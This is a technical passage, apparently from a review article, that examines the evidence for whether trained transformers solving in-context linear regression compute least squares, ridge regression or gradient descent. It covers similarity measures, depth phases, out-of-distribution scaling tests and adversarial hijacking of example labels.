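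$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta^\top x)^2\right] = \delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\,\delta = \delta^\top\Sigma_q\,\delta .$$

Akyürek and colleagues' queries have unit variance in every direction, so the mean squared prediction difference is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ and their two measures are equal for linear predictors. Von Oswald and colleagues' inputs are uniform on $(-1,1)$, so each coordinate has variance $1/3$ and the mean squared prediction difference is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/3$. They average the absolute difference instead, which gives between 0.46 and 0.5 times $\lVert\delta\rVert$, depending on how many coordinates $\delta$ is spread over.

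For these predictors, small prediction distances and small sensitivity distances are the same piece of evidence. The cosine similarity adds no further evidence, because it compares only the directions of the same two vectors.

The measures can come apart when a predictor is not linear in the query. The difference between two such predictors is then $\delta^\top x + r(x)$, where $\delta$ is the difference between their induced weight vectors and $r$ is the part that no linear model can fit. The least squares fit makes $r$ uncorrelated with $x$, so for queries with unit variance

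$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat y_A - \hat y_B)^2\right] = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[r(x)^2\right].$$

The gap between Akyürek and colleagues' two measures is therefore the size of the nonlinear part. To check linearity, they also measured how much of the transformer's output a linear function of the query could explain. With fewer examples than dimensions, the output became linear only gradually, and they conclude that the model does not choose among purely linear functions.

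For a nonlinear predictor, the sensitivity also changes from query to query. If the queries are Gaussian with unit variance, the average sensitivity over queries still equals the induced weight vector, by Stein's lemma. The sensitivity at a single query may be quite different from that vector.

Comparing sensitivities also fails to detect constant offsets, because the derivative of a constant is zero. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) describes a trained model with one-dimensional inputs. Given 50 examples, its outputs at 100 query points closely followed the least squares line. One part of the output had the slope of that line but was slightly off in level, which another part corrected. The sensitivity of the uncorrected part alone would have matched that of least squares. The linear attention model in *In-context learning of closed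 form solution to simple linear regression task* also reproduced the least squares line from 50 examples. This is a weak test of the algorithm, because many methods give nearly the same line when there are 50 examples and only a slope and an intercept to estimate.

### Matching the best predictor is the same as having low error

Let $p$ be the Bayes-optimal predictor, the mean of the correct answer $t$ given the examples and the query. For any other predictor $f$,

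$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-t)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f-p)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(p-t)^2\right].$$

The cross term vanishes because $p-t$ averages to zero for fixed examples and query. The model's error therefore exceeds the minimum by exactly the squared difference between its prediction and the optimal predictor's.

On noiseless data with Gaussian weights, OLS is the optimal predictor, so saying that the model's predictions match OLS is the same as saying that its error is close to the minimum. The errors of 0.02 and 0.0006 that Garg and colleagues reported for 20 and 40 examples are also the squared differences between the model's predictions and those of OLS. A match means that training succeeded and rules out algorithms that cannot reach such a low error, such as one gradient step, but it does not distinguish among the algorithms that can.

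### Deep models match OLS and, with noise, ridge regression

Akyürek and colleagues' main model has 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and 4 attention heads, the combination that gave the lowest validation loss in their search. On noiseless problems in eight dimensions, both of its normalised differences from OLS were below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The other reference predictors fit considerably worse, and nearest-neighbour averages fit worst.

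Whether a difference below 0.01 rules out an alternative to OLS depends on the number of examples. The table gives the expected normalised squared difference between OLS and each of two alternatives on such data, calculated directly. The single gradient step uses the best step size for each number of examples.

| Examples in 8 dimensions | Ridge regression, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Best single gradient step |
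|---|---|---|
| 4 | below 0.003 | 0.19 |
| 8 | roughly 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 16 | about 0.0005 | 0.36 |

A model within 0.01 of OLS cannot be taking a single gradient step at any of these lengths, but with 4 or 16 examples it could be running ridge regression with a small penalty. The size of the difference alone could rule this out only near eight examples, where the problems are also hardest to solve accurately.

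The gradient baseline also performs worse than it could on long sequences, because the step in Akyürek and colleagues' formula multiplies the sum of the examples' gradients, not their average, by a fixed rate. In eight dimensions, the best rate for $N$ examples is proportional to $1/(N+9)$, so no single rate suits every length. A rate tuned for 8 examples would give a normalised error of about 3.1 with 40 examples, three times the error of always predicting zero. The best rate for 40 examples would give an error of 0.18. Using a fixed rate therefore exaggerates how badly gradient descent fits, though even the best single step is far from OLS.

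On noisy data, the closest reference was always ridge regression with the optimal penalty. This result is more specific than a match with OLS, because the reference changes with the data and the transformer's predictions change with it. But it still follows from low error, because a model whose excess error is less than a quarter of the squared difference between the optimal ridge predictor and another predictor must be closer to the optimal one. Akyürek and colleagues claim only that the model's behaviour matches the optimal predictor, and they turn to the hidden states for evidence about how the model computes it.

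### The depth phases

Smaller models cannot always reach the optimal predictor, so their errors say more about the computation. Akyürek and colleagues varied the depth on noiseless data and tuned the other settings, such as hidden size, for each depth. They then found the closest reference predictor, averaging over sequences with fewer examples than dimensions:

| Layers | Closest reference predictor |
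|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, but a poor fit in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | OLS |

They call these regimes algorithmic phases. Varying the hidden size produced a similar change. Models came close to ridge regression at a hidden size of 16 for eight-dimensional problems and 32 for sixteen-dimensional ones. At these sizes a token cannot hold a full $d\times d$ matrix, which would need 64 and 256 numbers respectively, so the models cannot be using the researchers' ridge regression construction in its original form.

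The match between one-layer models and gradient descent is weak evidence, because a bad model can be closest to a gradient step just because its predictions are small. With four examples in eight dimensions, a model that ignores the examples and always predicts zero has a normalised squared difference of 0.31 from the best single gradient step, about 0.47 from ridge regression with $\lambda=0.1$, and 0.50 from OLS. The gradient step is closest only because its predictions are the smallest of the three. More generally, with fewer examples than dimensions, any model that returns less than half of the OLS prediction is closer to the best single step than to OLS.

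A one-layer model can also be expected to fit poorly because Akyürek and colleagues put inputs and labels in separate tokens, and it has no earlier layer that could join them before the gradient step.

The ridge phase could also be a few gradient steps, since early-stopped gradient descent resembles ridge regression. To see which reference would come closest to such a model, take four examples in eight dimensions, with non-zero eigenvalues 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 and 4 for the covariance matrix $S$. Gradient descent takes steps of size 0.25, and Iterative Newton starts from $S/16$. The single-step reference uses the size that is best on average for four examples. The table gives normalised squared differences from each reference:

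| Algorithm | One gradient step | Ridge, $\lambda=2$ | Ridge, $\lambda=0.1$ | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 gradient steps | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.101 | 0.115 |
| 3 gradient steps | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| 8 gradient steps | 0.081 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| 40 gradient steps | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| 3 Newton iterations | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.119 | 0.134 |
| 4 Newton iterations | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.084 | 0.097 |

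As the number of gradient steps grows, the closest reference changes from one step of gradient descent to ridge regression and then to OLS. Akyürek and colleagues observed the same phases with increasing depth, but here the algorithm stays the same throughout. Newton's method goes through the same sequence. The phases could therefore come from a single iterative algorithm that gets further in deeper models or from a switch between algorithms.

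The classification also depends on which ridge penalties are used for comparison. If the only ridge reference had $\lambda=0.1$, three gradient steps would be classified as one gradient step, while eight would still be classified as ridge regression. Akyürek and colleagues used this penalty in a follow-up experiment on problems with 1 to 20 dimensions, which tested how large a model must be before it is closer to OLS than to ridge regression. One attention head was enough in every dimension, while the required depth and hidden size rose in jumps as the dimension increased. But with four examples in eight dimensions, the two references differ by less than 0.003, so the test depends on a small difference.

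The comparison would be more useful if the reference predictors included gradient descent with several steps. Predictors that are close overall can still differ clearly on some queries. In the example above, three gradient steps recover all of the true weight in the strongest direction, while ridge regression with $\lambda=2$ recovers 89% of it, so queries along that direction would distinguish the two.

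### One linear layer and one tuned gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues compared their single linear attention layer with one-step gradient descent on 10,000 validation tasks. They chose the step size by line search to minimise the loss on 10,000 training tasks. They report excellent agreement on all three measures over a wide range of hyperparameters, and plot it over the course of training. They did not expect an exact match, since the layer's weights could contain a nonzero starting weight vector.

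Tuning the step size makes the comparison fair, because training also optimizes the layer's step size. This tuning affects only the distances. For example, a step 10% too long would change the sensitivity distance by a tenth of the weight vector's length and leave the cosine at 1.

In this setting too, the measures give the same information as the loss. The layer's prediction is a weighted sum of products of token entries, and one-step gradient descent is the best possible sum of this kind for these data. The earlier identity therefore holds with one-step gradient descent in place of the Bayes-optimal predictor, so the mean squared difference between the layer's predictions and those of gradient descent equals the layer's excess loss. The distances are easier to read than loss curves because they grow with the square root of the excess loss. If the layer's loss were 1% above that of gradient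 descent, the loss curves would be hard to tell apart, but the predictions would typically differ by 7% of the size of a label.

The agreement rules out OLS as a description of this layer, because the cosine between the weight vectors of one-step gradient descent and OLS is only about 0.7 with ten examples in ten dimensions. But a single linear attention layer cannot compute OLS anyway. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that "the underlying algorithms could still be different" despite this agreement, so they add the weight comparison and tests on other data.

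### How cosine similarity misleads

A cosine near 1 is evidence for one algorithm over another only if the rival would give a clearly lower value. This depends on the examples. Suppose the true weights are $(1,1)$ along the two eigenvectors of $S$. On noiseless data OLS returns $(1,1)$, and one gradient step returns a multiple of the two eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalues | Direction after one step | Cosine with OLS | Angle |
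|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.8 | (1, 0.8) | 0.994 | 6° |
| 1 and 0.1 | (1, 0.1) | 0.774 | 39° |

If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.8, a cosine of 0.99 between the sensitivities of a transformer and of one gradient step barely distinguishes gradient descent from OLS, because a transformer that computes OLS would score 0.994. The same measurement would rule out OLS if the eigenvalues were 1 and 0.1.

Unequal eigenvalues do not always help distinguish gradient descent from OLS. If the true weights are $(3,1)$ and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, one gradient descent step from zero gives a multiple of $(3,0.1)$, whose cosine with the OLS weights is 0.96. A step of size 1 recovers only a tenth of the weight in the weak direction, but the large weight in the strong direction dominates the cosine. An average cosine over many tasks combines tasks like this with more informative ones.

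Garg and colleagues measured query gradients before von Oswald and colleagues did, but only their direction. They computed the derivative of the trained model's prediction with respect to the query, scaled it to unit length, and took its inner product with the true weight vector and with that vector's projection onto the space spanned by the examples. Over 1,280 prompts, the gradient aligned almost perfectly with the projection for every number of examples. It also aligned almost perfectly with the true vector when there were at least 20 examples, because the projection then equals the true vector.

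This measure does not capture whether the model's predictions have the right size, which the error measurements show separately. It distinguishes OLS from a single plain gradient step on these data. In 20 dimensions, the cosine between one gradient step and the true weights is about 0.70 with 20 examples and 0.81 with 40, well short of near-perfect alignment. However, once an algorithm has nearly converged, its weight vector points in the same direction as that of OLS, so the measure does not distinguish between the converging methods.

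Similar problems arise in research on language models. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) examines cosine scores that compare the effect of in-context examples with that of fine-tuning on them. One score compares attention maps, but according to the paper, the map that the model produces without examples can dominate it. A model whose map changes more therefore scores lower, even if the change is in a better direction. The paper proposes comparing only the changes to the maps.

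It also adds a baseline of untrained transformers. These models have not learned any optimization algorithm, so any similarity they show between in-context examples and fine-tuning must have another cause. On one of the scores, the untrained baselines scored slightly higher than ordinary gradient descent. In the regression experiments, the cosine between the rival algorithms can serve as a baseline, since it shows how high a wrong algorithm would score.

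### Sensitivity to the example labels

The query sensitivity gives the induced weight vector, but it does not show how each example contributed to it. For that, one can differentiate the prediction with respect to an example's label. For one-step gradient descent,

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial y_i} = \frac{\eta}{N}\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}},$$

and for OLS, with at least as many independent examples as dimensions,

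$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial y_i} = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_{\text{query}} .$$

After one gradient step, a label's influence on the prediction depends only on its own input and the query, whereas in OLS it depends on all the inputs through $X^\top X$. *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (2025) interprets the OLS formula as a form of attention in which $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ determines how similar an input is to the query. On this reading, both methods predict with a weighted sum of labels, but in OLS the other examples change the measure of similarity.

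The earlier two-dimensional example, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, labels 2 and 1, and the query $(0,3)$, shows how large this effect can be. With $\eta=1$, the first label has no influence on the one-step prediction because its input is orthogonal to the query, but its influence on the OLS prediction is $-3$. If the second input is replaced with $(0,1)$, the first label's influence on the OLS prediction becomes zero, even though the first input and the query are unchanged. Its influence on the one-step prediction remains zero.

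A gradient step preconditioned by a fixed matrix behaves like a plain step in this test, since its label influences don't depend on the other inputs either. With two or more gradient steps, the influences do depend on the other inputs. After two steps of size $\eta$, the influence is $\frac1N x_i^\top(2\eta I - \eta^2 S)\,x_{\text{query}}$, where $S$ depends on every input. The test can therefore separate single-step methods from all the others. Telling several steps apart from ridge regression or OLS would require comparing the sizes of the influences with the formula for each method.

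In a single linear attention layer, no choice of weights lets the other inputs affect a label's influence, so the test is only informative for deeper models. In softmax attention, each label's influence depends on all the inputs because they appear in the denominator. But in a layer with one softmax head, the ratio between two labels' influences still depends only on their own inputs and the query, so an experimenter could compare ratios.

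None of the three groups used label sensitivities in its main comparisons, although automatic differentiation makes them as easy to compute as query sensitivities.

Garg and colleagues provide indirect evidence from an experiment in which they set the query equal to one of the example inputs. When there are no more examples than dimensions, OLS gives that example's label an influence of 1 and the other labels an influence of 0, so it returns that example's label. The transformer's error was 0.001 with 10 examples in 20 dimensions. One gradient step, with the best step size for ordinary queries, would have an expected error of 0.24, because it shrinks the correct label's contribution and adds contributions from the other nine. The transformer must have suppressed those other contributions, which takes more than one step.

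Duplicating a noiseless example is a simpler test that requires no derivatives. The copy adds no information, so the OLS prediction stays the same, but a single gradient step counts the copied label twice. The table shows the OLS and gradient descent ($\eta=1$) predictions before and after duplicating the second example, $(1,1)$ with label 1, in the two-dimensional problem.

| Method | Original examples | Second example duplicated |
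|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, sum always divided by 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| One gradient step, sum divided by the number of examples | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ten gradient steps, gradient averaged over the examples | −2.42 | −2.02 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 0.1$ | −2.06 | −2.15 |
| OLS | −3 | −3 |

The first row describes a linear attention layer, which has the divisor built into its weights. The ridge regression prediction changes slightly because the second copy gives the data more weight relative to the penalty. The prediction after ten gradient steps also changes, because the copy alters the eigenvalues of $S$ and slows convergence in the weak direction. With enough steps, this effect disappears and the prediction approaches $-3$ with or without the copy. A model whose prediction changes when the copy is added is therefore not computing OLS exactly, but if the prediction stays the same, the model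 could be running any method that converges to OLS.

The copy also makes the sequence longer, and length alone can change a transformer's predictions. To control for this, the experimenter could make the original sequence equally long by adding a pair with a zero input and a zero label. This pair affects a method's prediction only if the method divides by the number of examples. The labels must be noiseless, because with noisy labels a second identical pair would count as a second measurement and should change the best prediction.

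## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

Changing the scale of the inputs can distinguish two methods that agree on a model's training data. Suppose there are 10,000 examples whose inputs are single numbers with variance 1. One gradient step with $\eta=1$ estimates the weight as the average of $y_ix_i$, while OLS divides that average by the average of $x_i^2$. The divisor is within a few percent of 1, so the two estimates are almost equal. If every input doubles, the divisor becomes about 4. OLS still returns the true weight, but the gradient step returns about four times as much.

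Several groups have tested trained transformers on inputs unlike their training data. Such a test can exclude an algorithm only if we know how that algorithm behaves on those inputs. For some changes to the inputs, all the candidate algorithms behave alike, so the test cannot show which one the transformer uses.

### How each algorithm responds to a change of scale

Gradient descent from zero, OLS, ridge regression and Iterative Newton all multiply the vector of labels by a matrix that depends only on the inputs. Multiplying every label by $c$ therefore multiplies their predictions by $c$. On noiseless data, multiplying the true weights by $c$ has the same effect. Testing whether a model's predictions scale this way cannot distinguish between these algorithms, but a model that fails the test is not running any of them on those data.

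Scaling the inputs is more informative. If every input, including the query, doubles while the true weights stay fixed, the labels also double. Each term $y_i\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$ in a one-step prediction is a product of three doubled quantities, so the prediction grows by a factor of 8. The OLS weight vector doesn't change, so the OLS prediction doubles, as does the correct answer. For the other algorithms, the factor depends on the eigenvalue $s$ of the examples' covariance matrix. The table gives the factor for queries along one eigenvector, with $\eta=1$, ridge penalty $m=0.1$ and Newton's starting scale $a=1$.

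| Algorithm | Factor at $s=0.1$ | Factor at $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 8 | 8 |
| 8 gradient steps | 3.5 | −13,120 |
| Ridge regression | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 8 Newton iterations, same $a$ | 2.2 | below $-10^{301}$ |
| 8 Newton iterations, $a$ reset for the new inputs | 2 | 2 |
| OLS | 2 | 2 |

Gradient descent with a fixed step size diverges when the inputs are large enough, because doubling the inputs quadruples the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian. A transformer's failure on large inputs is therefore evidence against it computing ordinary least squares (OLS), but not against it performing gradient descent.

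### Why the single linear layer had to agree

Von Oswald and colleagues trained their linear attention layer on inputs uniform on $(-1,1)$. They then tested it on inputs uniform on $(-\alpha,\alpha)$ and, separately, on true weights multiplied by $\alpha$. In both tests the layer, one-step gradient descent and the midpoint between them had the same loss, and on larger inputs that loss rose quickly. The rise can be calculated. With ten examples in ten dimensions and the step size that is best at $\alpha=1$, the squared error relative to always predicting zero is

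$$1 - 1.01\,\alpha^2 + 0.505\,\alpha^4 .$$

This is 49.5% at $\alpha=1$, 128% at $\alpha=1.5$ and 504% at $\alpha=2$. OLS would have no error at any of these scales.

The shared failure rules out OLS, which a single linear layer cannot compute anyway, but it provides little information about the layer's weights. Every term in the layer's prediction is a product of three token entries, so doubling the inputs and labels multiplies the prediction by 8 for any choice of weights. The difference between the layer's prediction and gradient descent's grows by the same factor, so the larger inputs magnify a difference that was already measurable on the training distribution.

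Scaling the true weights by $\alpha$ is a slightly harder test of the layer. Two of the four terms in its full prediction, the gradient term and one cross term, grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The cross term that contains only inputs stays constant, and the term that contains the average squared label grows as $\alpha^2$. If this last term were 1% of the prediction at $\alpha=1$, it would be about 10% at $\alpha=10$. Agreement with gradient descent at large $\alpha$ is therefore some evidence that the weights producing this term are close to zero.

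Von Oswald and colleagues also drew inputs from normal, exponential or Laplace distributions, each with probability one third, and again found nearly the same loss for the layer and gradient descent. The exponential inputs make this a useful check on the weights because they are always positive, so in ten dimensions 55% of their average squared length lies along the single direction $(1,\dots,1)$. If the 10% weight discrepancy that barely raises the training loss were spread evenly over the 100 entries of the main block, all with the same sign, the step along $(1,\dots,1)$ would be 32% too long. Matching weights would guarantee agreement on new distributions, because the layer applies a fixed formula. But the evidence for the match was mainly heat maps, and this test could have exposed an error they hid.

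### Applying one layer fifty times

A layer that has learned an update rule should still work when it is applied repeatedly to its own output. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this with a layer trained for a single application. Without adjustment, the loss soon diverged for both the layer and gradient descent with the step size tuned for one step. When they multiplied each update by a damping factor of 0.75, both losses fell steadily and equally over 50 steps. Across the damping factors they tried, gradient descent was slightly more robust than the layer.

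The divergence comes from the step size. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $s$ grows if $\eta s$ exceeds 2. The best single step for these data has $\eta\approx1.52$, so the error grows when $s$ is above 1.32. The largest eigenvalue in a sequence is typically about 1, but some sequences exceed this limit, and after many steps their errors dominate the average. Damping raises the limit to 1.76, which very few sequences reach.

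When the layer is applied once, half of the 242 entries in its two matrix products have no effect on the prediction. They affect it on the second application, because the first changes the example tokens and gives the query token a nonzero label entry. Small errors in these matrix entries could build up over 50 applications, which may be why gradient descent was slightly more robust than the trained layer.

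Applying the layer repeatedly converges to least squares only if each pass turns the example labels into residuals, which depends on the sign convention used to read the layer's output. The experiment therefore supports the view that the layer performs a repeatable gradient step, but only under a suitable convention. It also does not show that a network would repeat the step without being trained to do so.

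### Where the architecture leaves more freedom

Agreement with gradient descent is more informative when the architecture doesn't determine how predictions scale. Von Oswald and colleagues ran the same tests on deeper linear networks, comparing them with GD++, their variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. A network that applied one layer twice behaved almost identically to GD++ on all the new inputs. A network with five different layers matched GD++ less closely far from the training range, most clearly on the new distributions.

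Experiments on models with more than two layers also clipped the entries of every token to the range from −10 to 10 after each step, for both the transformer and gradient descent. Clipping stabilised training, but it also limits the loss on large inputs. Once both methods reach the limit, their losses level off because of the clipping, not the algorithm, so the comparison is informative only at smaller scales.

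A softmax layer with two heads also resembled gradient descent on unfamiliar inputs, but this agreement cannot continue for arbitrarily large inputs. The softmax returns a weighted average of the values, so the prediction cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the largest example label. As the inputs are scaled up by a factor $\alpha$, the prediction must eventually grow only in proportion to $\alpha$, while a gradient step grows as $\alpha^3$. The agreement beyond the training range means that the trained attention weights remained in the region where the softmax is nearly linear.

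On inputs much larger than those in training, a linear attention layer with LayerNorm had a lower loss than gradient descent. The normalisation explains this without the layer having learned a better algorithm. Doubling the inputs and labels doubles every token, but LayerNorm removes the change, so a single layer's prediction stays the same. If such a layer matched the best gradient step at $\alpha=1$, its relative error on doubled inputs ($\alpha=2$) would be 62%, compared with 504% for gradient descent. The layer's prediction would be too small because the correct answer has doubled, while gradient descent would overshoot.

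### Inputs with a different covariance

Zhang and colleagues also studied covariate shift, a change in the covariance of the inputs, for the single linear layer. The trained layer uses one fixed preconditioner, which for long sequences is the inverse of the training covariance $\Lambda$. If the test inputs have covariance $\Lambda'$, the layer's induced weight vector approaches $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda'w$ as the number of examples grows, where $w$ is the true weight vector. For a layer trained on inputs with unit variance in every direction, the induced weight approaches four times the true weight in a direction with test variance 4, and a tenth of it in a direction with test variance 0.1. OLS recovers the true weight in both cases.

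More varied training data cannot fix this in a single layer. Suppose all sequences are very long, and the variance in some direction is 1 in half of the training sequences and 0.1 in the other half. The layer can learn only one multiplier for that direction. The multiplier with the lowest average error is 1.009, which recovers about 101% of the weight in the first half and 10% in the second. To do well on both, a network needs to respond to the covariance of the current examples.

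Zhang and colleagues found that more complex transformers generalised better under covariate shift, especially if the training sequences had varying covariances. This suggests that such models make a correction that depends on the examples. OLS, several gradient steps and Newton's method all do this, so the result does not support one over the others. The result also shows that a model's behaviour on unfamiliar covariances depends on the variety of its training data, so experimenters should not expect a model trained on one covariance to behave like a general regression program.

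### Directions that training never included

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested a more extreme shift. They trained GPT-2-type transformers on problems in 20 dimensions with 40 examples, but drew all the training inputs from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested the models on inputs from that subspace, from the 10 dimensions orthogonal to it, and from the whole space. OLS works equally well in either subspace, but the transformers performed well in the training subspace and much worse in the orthogonal one. Their error rose gradually as the orthogonal component's share of each input increased.

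Hill and colleagues also tested whether the transformer applies ordinary least squares (OLS) to the part of each input that lies in the training subspace and ignores the rest. They ran OLS on inputs projected onto that subspace. Its error differed from the transformer's, so the model was not doing this.

These results show that neither OLS nor plain gradient descent, which treats all directions alike, describes the model on all inputs. They are weaker evidence about what the model computes in its training subspace. The training loss does not depend on how the network's first linear map treats the absent directions, so minimizing it need not give the corresponding weights useful values. If those weights are not zero, the unfamiliar component of an input can enter the internal features that represent the familiar component and corrupt them. A network that ran OLS perfectly on the corrupted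 features would then do worse than OLS on inputs projected onto the training subspace. The control therefore excludes a model that ignores the new directions, but not one that runs a standard algorithm on corrupted features.

In a second experiment, Hill and colleagues confined the true weights, rather than the inputs, to a subspace and obtained very similar results. Failure outside the subspace is easier to explain in this case. A predictor restricted to weights in the subspace can find the true weights from 10 examples, while minimum-norm OLS in 20 dimensions needs 20 and, with only 10, has an expected squared error of half the label variance. Training therefore rewards a model for assuming that the weights lie in the subspace, and a model that learns this assumption better must do worse when it is false. OLS on inputs projected onto the subspace makes the same assumption and fails in the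 same way.

Hill and colleagues also compared errors within the training subspace. With enough examples to determine the weights, the OLS error was several orders of magnitude below the transformer's, and they conclude that transformers do not implement OLS even on familiar data. This gap is consistent with the small error that Garg and colleagues found. The gap rules out exact OLS, but an iterative method that stops early also leaves some error, as did the ridge regression baseline. A small error could also come from imperfect training. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) distinguishes between an architecture that cannot express a precise algorithm and training that fails to find one the architecture can express.

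### A signature of familiar prompts

To find out what changes inside the network, Hill and colleagues collected the vectors just before the final readout, one for each input in a prompt. For each prompt, they computed the singular vectors of this collection, which are the directions along which the vectors are largest overall. For prompts from the training subspace, two directions dominated and were almost the same from prompt to prompt. Hill and colleagues call these two directions a spectral signature. For unfamiliar prompts, the vectors were spread more evenly across directions, and the main directions varied.

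They fitted a region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts, based on how closely each prompt's top two directions matched the usual ones. For the model trained on the subspace, the region contained 94% of new prompts from that subspace but only 19% of prompts from the orthogonal one. For a model trained on the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the first model's gap reflects its training data rather than a peculiarity of the orthogonal prompts. Prompts with a closer match also tended to have lower loss.

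The signature affects the prediction as well as the representation. The readout vector converts the final representation into a prediction. In familiar prompts, the top two directions accounted for about 90% of this vector's squared length, and the next eight for less than 1%. In orthogonal prompts, the shares were 35% and 39%, so the readout depended on a different part of the representation than in familiar prompts.

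This is good evidence that the network processes unfamiliar prompts differently, and the signature could be used to warn that a prediction is unreliable. However, it does not show which algorithm the network runs. The two directions lie just before the readout and need only encode the result, so a network could produce them by running gradient descent, Newton's method or something unknown.

### Labels beyond the training range

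Scaling the labels cannot distinguish the textbook algorithms from one another, but it provides clear evidence against all of them in standard transformers. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained softmax transformers with 1 to 18 layers on functions $f(x)=ax+b$ of a single input. In the main setup, they drew $a$, $b$ and $x$ from a standard normal distribution. At test time they increased the standard deviation $\sigma$ of $a$ and $b$ and left the inputs unchanged, which multiplies every label by about $\sigma$.

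The squared error of any predictor that is linear in the labels should therefore remain a constant share of the error from always predicting zero. The table compares the squared errors of the 12-layer model with those of a predictor that averages the labels of the three nearest examples.

| $\sigma$ | Always zero | 12-layer transformer | Share | Nearest three | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 | 0.0 | about 0% | 0.03 | 1.4% |
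| 3 | 19.22 | 0.3 | 1.6% | 0.27 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 52.23 | 2.9 | 5.6% | 1.09 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 199.31 | 73.5 | 37% | 4.01 | 2.0% |

The nearest-neighbour average is linear in the labels, so its share stays nearly constant. The transformer's share rises from almost zero to 37%. No fixed number of gradient steps, fixed ridge penalty, or version of OLS or Newton's method can explain this rise. The 18-layer model did only a little better, with an error of 64.6 at $\sigma=10$.

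Naim and colleagues trace the failure to what they call boundary values, which the predictions do not exceed. They trained some models with $a$, $b$ and $x$ uniform on $(-5,5)$, so no training label could exceed $5\times5+5=30$. When they tested the largest of these models on $f(x)=9x$, its predictions followed the line up to about 30 and then stayed flat, and did the same at −30. Much further from zero, the predictions became erratic. Training on wider distributions moved the boundaries outward but made the models less accurate on small values.

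Some researchers conclude from a limit on the models' outputs that the models do not perform linear regression, and conjecture that they interpolate between stored patterns from training. But a limit on the output does not reveal how the network computes values below it. GPT-2, for example, applies LayerNorm just before its final linear readout. LayerNorm limits the length of the final vector, which limits the size of the prediction regardless of what the earlier layers compute. Training must make this limit large enough for the labels in the training data, but puts little pressure on the model to make it larger.

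For the 12-layer model trained on normal distributions, Naim and colleagues report boundary values of about ±13.7. By a rough calculation, cutting off OLS predictions at those values would give an expected squared error of about 2 at $\sigma=5$ and 41 at $\sigma=10$, compared with measured errors of 2.9 and 73.5. Such a limit on the output could therefore account for more than half of the error, but the rest must come from errors on values below the cutoff or from the effect of large labels among the model's examples.

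These results do not contradict theory on the single linear layer. When correctly trained, such a layer is linear in the labels, so the theory predicts no loss of relative accuracy when the true weights grow.

### Examples chosen to mislead

Random changes may miss the inputs on which two algorithms differ most. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) searched for such inputs deliberately in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. In their hijacking attacks, an adversary changes some examples to force a chosen prediction for the query. If two models compute the same function, an attack designed for one should force the same prediction from the other.

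Hijacking attacks can distinguish between algorithms, as the two-dimensional problem from earlier sections shows. Its inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with labels 2 and $y_2$, and the query is $(0,3)$. One gradient step with $\eta=1$ predicts $1.5y_2$, and OLS predicts $3y_2-6$. Both algorithms are easy to hijack, but an adversary who wants a prediction of 30 must choose $y_2=20$ against the gradient step and $y_2=12$ against OLS. The first attack makes OLS predict 54, and the second makes the gradient step predict 18.

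Anwar and colleagues proved that an adversary can make the trained linear layer predict any value by changing a single example. Their formula for the attack also worked on linear layers that they trained in the usual way. The same attacks on GPT-2-type transformers of various depths, trained on 20 dimensions and 40 examples, made the predictions worse but did not force the chosen values. The standard transformers were therefore not taking one gradient step, which their low error on ordinary data had already shown. The attacks do not test whether the models take many steps.

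The comparison with OLS is more informative because OLS matches these models on ordinary data. The researchers created attacks against each and measured how much the two sets of predictions then differed. The difference grew as the attack's target moved away from the correct answer. When attacks changed three example inputs, the predictions stayed much closer if the attack was designed against OLS than if it was designed against the transformer. When attacks changed seven labels, this asymmetry appeared only in the 12- and 16-layer models, and the 16-layer model behaved unusually throughout.

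The asymmetry suggests that the transformer shares some of OLS's weaknesses and has others of its own. An attack on the transformer searches for inputs where that particular network fails, and OLS need not fail on the same inputs. The transformer therefore isn't computing exact OLS on those inputs, but it could still be using an iterative method that approximates OLS, because changing the inputs also changes how fast such a method converges. With 40 examples, an input of length 20 raises the largest eigenvalue to at least 10. At 10, gradient descent with a fixed step of 0.5 would multiply the error in the strongest direction by −4 at every step, or by nearly 17 million after 12 steps. Attacks on such a method would exploit this and mostly leave OLS unharmed. Anwar and colleagues compared the transformers with OLS and with one gradient step, but not with several steps.

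Attacks on labels have a different limitation, which is that a single label usually has little influence on the prediction. With 40 ordinary examples in 20 dimensions, each label's influence on the OLS prediction is typically about 0.16, so moving the prediction by one standard deviation of a label takes a change of about six standard deviations in a single label. A transformer with a limited range may not respond to a label that large. The researchers needed to change several labels to hijack the transformers, but their numerical search also did poorly against OLS when it changed only one label, even though one is always enough in principle to hijack OLS. The difficulty of single-label attacks is therefore not evidence that transformers resist them better than OLS does.

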